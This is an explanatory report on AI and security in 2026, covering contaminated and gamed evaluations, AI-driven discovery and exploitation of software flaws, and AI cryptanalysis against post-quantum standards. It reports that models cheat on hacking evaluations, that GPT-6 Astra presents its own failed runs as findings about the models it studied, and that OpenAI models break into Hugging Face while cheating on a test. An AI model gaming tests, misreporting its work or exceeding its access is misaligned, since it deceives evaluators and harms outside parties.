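Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which lets it reproduce answers instead of working them out. The testing company Artificial Analysis responded by increasing the share of hidden tests in its overall index from 20% to 45% during 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

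Models also find shortcuts. AISI detected cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that reaches a flag by a route the testers did not intend has not shown the skill they meant to measure, although in hacking the shortcut may take some skill too.

Even a legitimate high score may be little guide to how well a model would do a full day's work. Epoch AI found this when it gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average in the first round. An employee who submitted that work would have had to revise it, so it still counts as a failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer.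 It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

A second round in November tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them produced work that met Epoch's employee standard, not even the two at the top of its index of test scores.

Success at real work also depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% seven months earlier. The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of a model but 25% for writing some of the software that runs one. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that well-known charts exaggerate AI progress because testers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong,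 and real work is messier.

This should reassure a security agency more about some attacks than others. Epoch's standard may suit a biological weapon, where one bad judgement can spoil months of work, but hackers can often fail and try again. Epoch also didn't test hacking or weapons work, so its results give a general reason to doubt that high test scores mean real ability, but they don't establish that models are less dangerous than they look.

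A low score that reassures officials can also be badly out of date within about a year. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. When it launched in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

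### Secret or published tests

Secrecy keeps test questions out of training data and avoids giving attackers a list of useful skills to practise. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for the second reason. But it publishes its baselines, general methods and average results, so outsiders can see that "expert-level" means something different in hacking than in biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cutting through hype and misinformation as one purpose of publishing. AISI leaves out the names of models, so customers cannot use the results to choose the safer one.

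The American hacking test is more secret because its threshold is also classified. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

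An extra assessor would take time, and the government has a model for at most 30 days before other organisations get it, but the delay is probably worth accepting. When Epoch went back and checked a test written by professional mathematicians, it found errors in 42% of the problems. If the NSA's test is anywhere near as flawed, the agency could clear a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and nobody outside the government could currently notice.

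## Can AI break into computer systems as well as expert hackers?

The best AI models now find software flaws, and write working attacks that exploit them, about as well as leading human specialists. It is less certain that they can carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network without help, because most tests have used networks that nobody was defending.

### What a break-in involves

An intruder usually starts by learning what software the target runs, who works there and which machines can be reached from the internet. They may then get in by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. The first machine is rarely the one they want, so they have to gain wider permissions and reach other machines before they can steal, spy or sabotage. They have to do all of this without security staff noticing. Few intruders need to break encryption, which is a separate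 skill.

A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to repair it. Once they publish a repair, called a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

Finding a flaw means searching large amounts of code for a mistake. This work is easy to divide, since a thousand copies of a model can each read a different file. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a reliable way of making the program do what they want. Many flaws only crash the program, and modern systems contain protections that stop an attacker from getting any further.

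Running a whole campaign also takes planning, recovery from errors and some judgement about what will attract attention. Even a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long sequence. A model that completed each of 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries, would finish all 32 only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

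Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without finding it. Anthropic reported that the model found nearly all of the zero-days without human steering.

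Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it for defence. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and seven others joined at the launch, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The project later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body.

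By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two worst grades, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Its figures for these projects follow the serious flaws from discovery to repair:

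| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Still high or critical after checking | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers asked to receive unchecked.) About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, but maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Timing explains part of this, since industry custom allows about 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

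There were still few repairs in September, when Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger. By then the findings had grown to 26,153. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that the ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had graded, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Any count of "severe" flaws that relies on the model's grading is therefore probably much too high.

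The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

### A jump in exploitation, less clearly in discovery

The best independent review of the evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), partly supports Schneier. It found a large advance in exploiting flaws but could not determine how much better Mythos was at finding them.

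Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index of exploitation ability. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had called the two models equals were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or relying on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum.

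Skill at finding flaws in source code was harder to judge, because no test of it still separated the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the flaws published by 21 major software organisations. The number rated high or critical in severity exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The number kept rising, and Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 2,500 such flaws for July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

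Those numbers are impressive, but Project Glasswing funded extensive searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted in a large program.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, offers a fairer comparison because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

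Mythos Preview probably did improve discovery by raising fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of work, because a model that is good at exploitation can check a suspected flaw by trying to use it. Epoch AI also credited the model with better judgement of severity, but the maintainers' grades in the September ledger make that doubtful.

### Tests of whole attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on multi-step attacks against its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulations. One simulates a 32-step takeover of a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the other, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed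 it.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The forum thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quotes the institute's listed limitations. No security team was watching for the intruder, the testers had not set the security software to block anything, and a model lost no marks for triggering alarms. Quinn wrote on the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

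Other results also suggest that whole attacks are harder for models than single exploits. On a test of complete attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, although it had come close to the maximum score on two older hacking tests. The slightly stronger Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7%. Exploitation scores have risen further since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 real flaws in the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser.

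The most striking result came from an attack that nobody had ordered. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to Epoch AI, they combined at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. One incident is little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed, but this one happened on a working company's computers, not a test network.

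### "Not years, it is months"

On 22 June 2026, while an export-control order was keeping Anthropic's newest models offline, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), signed by six officials, predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

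The officials did not specify what would happen within months, but CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* takes them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would become broadly available to the public within the year. The statement cites no secret evidence for this, but the recent history of the field makes it plausible. CyberScoop puts open-source models six to eight months behind those of the leading companies. With that lag, a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between October and December 2026.

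The agencies told organisations to take systems off the internet if they did not need to be there, install patches faster, deal with equipment that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They conceded that this advice was not new, but thought organisations would now have less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.

### What attackers were doing by the summer

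Attacks did not rise sharply in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have exploited, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

VulnCheck also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. This is limited evidence because credit for finding flaws goes mostly to researchers and software companies, who want them repaired, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to tell anyone how.

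Among exploited flaws, the share that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. If criminals had been using AI to find large numbers of zero-days, that share should have risen, though some attacks of this kind take a long time to come to light.

However, the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80. The security company Recorded Future, whose count is smaller, found 215 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier, according to ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026). Even so, Recorded Future (2026) concluded that AI was mostly helping attackers with methods they already used, and that fully autonomous operations had not replaced those methods.

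The half-year also ended too early to support many firm conclusions. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing began only in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server without logging in. The British government took 32 of its services offline, largely as a precaution.

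AI contributed mainly to exploitation, the skill in which Epoch AI had found the clearest jump. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), people had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought them too complex to exploit. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI models. OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, later found the flaws independently, also with AI. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers say that the necessary chain of steps was close to the limit of what people could manage, and that frontier models have substantially lowered that barrier.

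A person at Calif still directed the work by deciding where the model should look, starting from a similar bug that dated back to 2004, as a consultant explains in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

People also caused much of the emergency. The developers had planned to release the patches before the details became public, but word spread early. A self-employed consultant posted the news online without knowing it was supposed to be secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). The security company Chainguard then released its own fix more than six hours before the agreed time. The foundation behind PHP had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, and Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that work on the underlying problem had stalled repeatedly.

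Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions soon afterwards. Amazon had recorded some attempts four days before the announcement, so a few attackers may have known about the flaws while they were still zero-days. It is not publicly known whether any of the attackers used AI. They may not have needed it, since the leaks and the early patch gave them enough information to work from.

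Three weeks later, ITPro found only a handful of confirmed break-ins and several experts who thought the danger was exaggerated. An attack that works in a demonstration often fails against a live website. But a security specialist quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* had warned that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, and some did. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that attackers used the flaws against devices made by the security company Check Point from 30 October, in some cases with destructive tools. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers breached a network affiliated with the US government.

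### The Binance theft

Eight days after the PHP patches, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to TechRadar's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026). The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a provocation.

Analysts interviewed the next day for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the thieves had used AI. Binance's report, published on 3 November, revealed that the thieves had used Binance's own AI.

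The operation took about five months. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), it began in June, when an engineer installed software that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the machine, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they deceived another employee with a fake job interview and infected that person's work computer. On 20 October they used this computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the systems that approve withdrawals.

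AI therefore helped with one stage of a campaign that people planned and mostly carried out. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* that the other steps did not require a language model. It is unclear whether the thieves needed the AI tool's skill or only its access to other people's computers. If they needed only the access, a much less capable program would have worked just as well.

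The two October cases involved different weaknesses. A website owner could fix the PHP flaws by installing a patch. At Binance, the attackers got in by deceiving employees, and Segal also blames overly broad permissions. An AI model that found every flaw in Binance's code might not have prevented the theft.

### Who gains, attackers or defenders?

The argument that AI favors defenders rests on their head start. A software company has its own source code, which outsiders often lack, and can search it for flaws before customers run the program. One patch can then protect everyone who installs it. Of 433 flaws in the Chrome browser in July 2026, Google had found 401 itself, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws that month,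 up from 309 a year before. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) is right that a growing list of published flaws need not mean growing danger, since people can fix the flaws on it.

Defenders may also have a limited number of old flaws left to fix. Jake Williams of the security company Hunter Strategy expects more long-lived bugs to surface but thinks there are only so many easy ones left. That hope is reasonable for a program that rarely changes, but most programs do change, and the AI systems that now write much new code add flaws of their own. PHP's developers patched 18 more flaws in November, including a critical one that a security company had found with AI.

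Attackers have a simpler task, because one unpatched machine may be enough. Publishing a patch helps them at first, since it shows where the flaw was. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi told The National that AI had made weaknesses easy to find, "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

The faster attackers exploit a flaw after a patch is released, the more organisations are still exposed, even if patching does not slow down. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 organisations use a program, and the number that have not installed a new patch halves every 30 days. If attackers take 120 days to exploit the flaw, 625 organisations are still exposed. At 80 days, about 1,575 are. If AI cut the time to five days, about 8,900 would be.

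Real patching can be slower than that. Four weeks after the emergency release, more than half of the roughly 50 million servers exposed to the PHP flaws were still unpatched, according to Cybernews. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that their developers no longer supported.

The evidence so far suggests that defenders have the advantage inside companies that write software, while attackers have it wherever someone else has to install the fix. Figures from Project Glasswing fit this pattern. Businesses using a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while volunteers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic has promised to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches.

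Large software companies are among the best placed to defend themselves, because they have staff, money and early access to the strongest models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes open-source projects, small and medium-sized businesses, and local utilities as particularly vulnerable. It also warns that AI defences have worked best in pilots and controlled settings, and that attackers could outpace defenders until these tools are widely used.

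Small organisations are even more exposed because of the systems attackers target. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck newly recorded as exploited were in systems for managing websites, and almost 14% were in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. A dental practice may depend on both and have no one whose job is to update them.

Water and electricity companies may also have to interrupt supply to update the computers that control their pumps or switches, and some of that equipment is so old that it will never receive a patch. These companies may get more protection from the agencies' simplest advice, to disconnect any machine that doesn't need to be on the internet, than from any AI tool.

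## What happens when AI surpasses mathematicians at codebreaking?

Most flaws that hackers exploit are mistakes in particular programs, which developers can patch. Encryption can also fail because someone finds a quicker way to solve the mathematical problem behind it. Every program that uses that encryption method is then weaker, even if its programmers made no mistakes. In 2026, AI models began making such discoveries before human mathematicians did. Nobody has publicly broken a widely used system, but OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

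### Problems that nobody has proved to be hard

Before two computers can exchange secret messages, they need a key, a long number that scrambles and unscrambles the text. Public-key encryption lets strangers agree on one over the open internet. Each side publishes one number and keeps a related one private, and the system is secure as long as nobody can work out the private number from the public one. RSA, introduced in 1977, relies on the difficulty of splitting a number into its prime factors. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to get 8,051, but finding the two primes from 8,051 takes longer. RSA commonly uses numbers with 617 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is newer and more compact, relies on a different calculation that is also easy to do but hard to reverse. Most digital signatures, which prove that a software update came from its maker, depend on RSA or elliptic curves.

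Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. The evidence for it is that capable people have tried for decades to find a fast solution and failed, but a better mathematician might succeed. In 1994, Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could solve both problems efficiently. His discovery undermined nearly all the public-key encryption then in use, although nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to exploit it.

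Post-quantum cryptography is the intended replacement. It runs on ordinary computers but uses problems that mathematicians think even a quantum computer could not solve in a practical amount of time. The main new US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that other candidates have fared badly. SIKE had passed early rounds of official testing before researchers broke it in 2022 in an hour on a standard PC. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a scheme that had survived for nearly 50 years. Their preliminary estimates put its security below the official threshold.

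Symmetric encryption, in which both sides use the same key, is less vulnerable. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in repeated rounds, and designers can add rounds or lengthen the key if attacks improve. But the two sides usually agree on their AES key by a public-key method, and an eavesdropper who breaks that step can read everything they encrypt with the key.

### Why data stolen today can be read later

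A spy can copy encrypted messages now and wait for a way to read them, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". US agencies warned about it in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023). In December 2026, the NSA said adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation should worry:

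*years to replace the encryption + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break it*

Suppose a defence ministry needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and its files must stay secret for 25 years. A file sent just before the change must stay secret until year 33. If someone can break the old encryption in year 15, that file is exposed for 18 years. If AI makes this possible in year 5, the ministry will still be using the old encryption when it is broken. Even replacing every system tomorrow would not protect files that a spy has already copied.

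### Why skill in mathematics carries over to codebreaking

AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, and an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Neither result affects encryption, but the methods used to train AI in mathematics also suit codebreaking. A computer can check whether an attack has recovered the key, and developers can start a model on weakened ciphers and gradually make them harder.

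Human codebreakers are also scarce. The main cryptography archive received about 2,300 papers in 2025, which suggests that there are a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one kind of post-quantum scheme. An AI company can run many copies of a model to follow leads that no professor would spend a month on.

Codebreaking therefore meets the four conditions that make a skill a serious security risk, and defenders are especially slow to respond. NIST, the US standards body, estimates that new encryption algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use.

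### The June order and the July results

The US government was already preparing for quantum computers when AI companies began publishing codebreaking results. On 23 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, agencies had 30 days to appoint someone to lead the work, and the White House budget office had 90 days to issue guidance on protecting the most important systems. Officials must also propose rules requiring federal contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030.

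On 28 July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two encryption methods. Neither attack affected software in use, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*.

One target was HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Working with a human researcher, the model halved HAWK's effective key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in powers of two, so halving the strength of a scheme that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break cuts the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers could double the size of the keys, but that would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

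The other target was a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the usual ten, which researchers study to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Working largely on its own, the model made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. Specialists had been studying AES for more than two decades, so the earlier attack was a demanding baseline. But the faster attack still needs more than 400 octillion messages, which a network carrying a billion messages a second would take about 13 trillion years to supply.

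Anthropic also worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa on CryptanalysisBench, a shared test of how well AI systems attack a range of ciphers. Researchers could use it to measure how often models fail, which they can't learn from a company's announcement of its two strongest attacks.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

Anthropic's next results concerned the standards governments have chosen to replace RSA. It gave drafts to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers on lattices on 30 November, with results found by unreleased Claude models. It also published the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

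Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a correct proof can still have little effect on security. Anthropic's main result is a faster quantum method for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the gain is "asymptotic". This means the work grows more slowly with problem size, so the method may be faster only on enormous problems.

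An invented example shows how a new method can be faster than an old one on large problems but slower on small ones. Suppose the old method takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes n^(2 log₂ n). At n = 256, the old method needs 2⁶⁴ steps and the new one 2¹²⁸. At n = 4,096, the old method needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one only 2²⁸⁸. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components of that size, so the new method would remain slower against them.

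The best outside assessment is *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers that had launched the day before the assessment came out. The group estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Its members expect the attack to improve soon, but they do not know whether any improvement will make real systems easier to break. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, thinks the gap between the theory and a practical attack remains very large, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

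The papers still changed how much experts should trust different kinds of lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. Anthropic reported less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, which are slower. CIRG agreed that the case for unstructured lattices had become stronger. It also mentioned separate new attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems must be.

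CIRG still recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort than this attack requires.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published the lattice papers, the US government announced that American AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which issued the joint statement, did not name the companies or the methods affected.

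Several news outlets, including Engadget in *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, linked the warnings to the lattice papers. But a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA was concerned about a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this in a statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

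| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found with | Unreleased Anthropic models | Unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models, separately |
| What they concern | Problems behind the new post-quantum standards | Some cryptography now protecting the internet, but not those standards |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Can outsiders check the work? | Yes | No |

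The weaknesses are probably in the older public-key systems. Mint's *AI exposed weaknesses in internet encryption* reports the same belief, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reports that on 3 December Google and Mozilla announced moves away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. The moves may point to a weakness in P-256, but both organisations already had a reason to leave it because of quantum computers.

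Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" but saw no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency, so his view is not wholly independent.

### Do the two official warnings conflict?

The NSA also issued its own warning on 2 December, describing the AI discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the joint statement, the NSA and the other agencies wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

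The two statements are compatible, because the joint statement denies only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. A threat can be significant even if an attack is years away, when the data must stay secret for decades. It can also be immediate but not widespread, if only a few organisations have the computing power to carry out the attack.

The agencies were also addressing different readers. The NSA's warning was mainly for people who run military and intelligence networks, whose secrets foreign governments will store for years. The joint statement had to reassure anyone with a bank account. It makes sense to tell an intelligence service to change its encryption at once and the public not to panic.

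*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the wording still caused confusion. The experts it cites saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. A manager could not tell from either statement whether to replace a system this month or in five years.

### Replacing the old systems

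The first deadline is 1 January 2027, from which new equipment for US national security systems must support the NSA's approved set of quantum-resistant algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant algorithms in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain's timetable is slower. Large organisations there should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. News accounts disagree about the deadline for US agencies. The Free Press Journal gives 2030, while Engadget gives 2035, with earlier dates for the most important systems.

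An organisation first has to find out where it uses encryption, which may include websites, door locks, printers and industrial controls. The hardest equipment to fix is the kind that checks software updates using a signature method built into the hardware. If attackers could forge those signatures, they could install their own software as though the manufacturer had sent it. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists this equipment among the NSA's priorities, because owners may have to replace the whole device.

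As Stern (2026) set out in March, the NSA's approved set relies on the strongest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use, and the agency expected no major changes to the list. Both algorithms use the structured lattices in which Anthropic now has less confidence. If someone found a practical attack on these lattices, organisations that had just replaced their cryptography would have to replace it again.

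CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also wants NIST to approve a wider range of methods, even if some are slower. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) emphasises "crypto-agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. That is probably the best investment for an organisation that can afford only one improvement, because it helps no matter which algorithm fails next.

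AI Frontiers considers a much worse possibility, that no secure public-key encryption exists. Symmetric encryption would survive, but strangers could no longer agree on a key without meeting or trusting an intermediary. A government could order that intermediary to hand over keys, so the article suggests dividing the intermediary's role among five providers in different countries, with any three needed to create a key. Showing that every public-key scheme is insecure would be much harder than breaking one, and Anthropic's findings on unstructured lattices are some evidence against this possibility.

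### Publish or keep secret?

Developers usually get 90 days to fix a software flaw before it becomes public. That would not work for encryption, which has no single developer and can take more than a decade to replace. In July, Anthropic asked what to do if a model found a practical attack on a widely used system, but left the question open. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had settled on a partial answer for the weaknesses they had found. They told the government, confirmed publicly that the weaknesses existed, and directed everyone to the replacement, but withheld their methods.

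The case for withholding the methods is strong while so many organisations still use the old systems. A spy agency could apply a published attack to messages it had already stored, and nobody could undo the damage. But secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third could too. Secret work in cryptography has been rediscovered before. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised essentially the same system as RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but RSA's inventors announced theirs in 1977.

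Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how serious the problem is. CIRG wants AI companies to share what their models tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort went into each attempt. An algorithm that has survived a million hours of attack by the best models deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested, and companies could publish that information without revealing how to break anything.

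The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. AI Frontiers warns that intelligence agencies have tended to keep such discoveries to themselves. But in this case, the NSA publicly urged people to abandon vulnerable systems, which will make future messages harder for it to read too.

Even the two weeks between Anthropic sharing the lattice drafts and publishing them caused trouble. By late November, rumours had spread that AI had broken a major cipher. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why people like him had to reassure owners of cryptocurrency. Mowshowitz is less sympathetic to the critics, some of whom had assumed that because the lattice result was harmless, nothing more serious was being withheld. He is right to question that assumption, but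 Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm by announcing early that its forthcoming papers did not threaten any system in use.

### The reported request to pause

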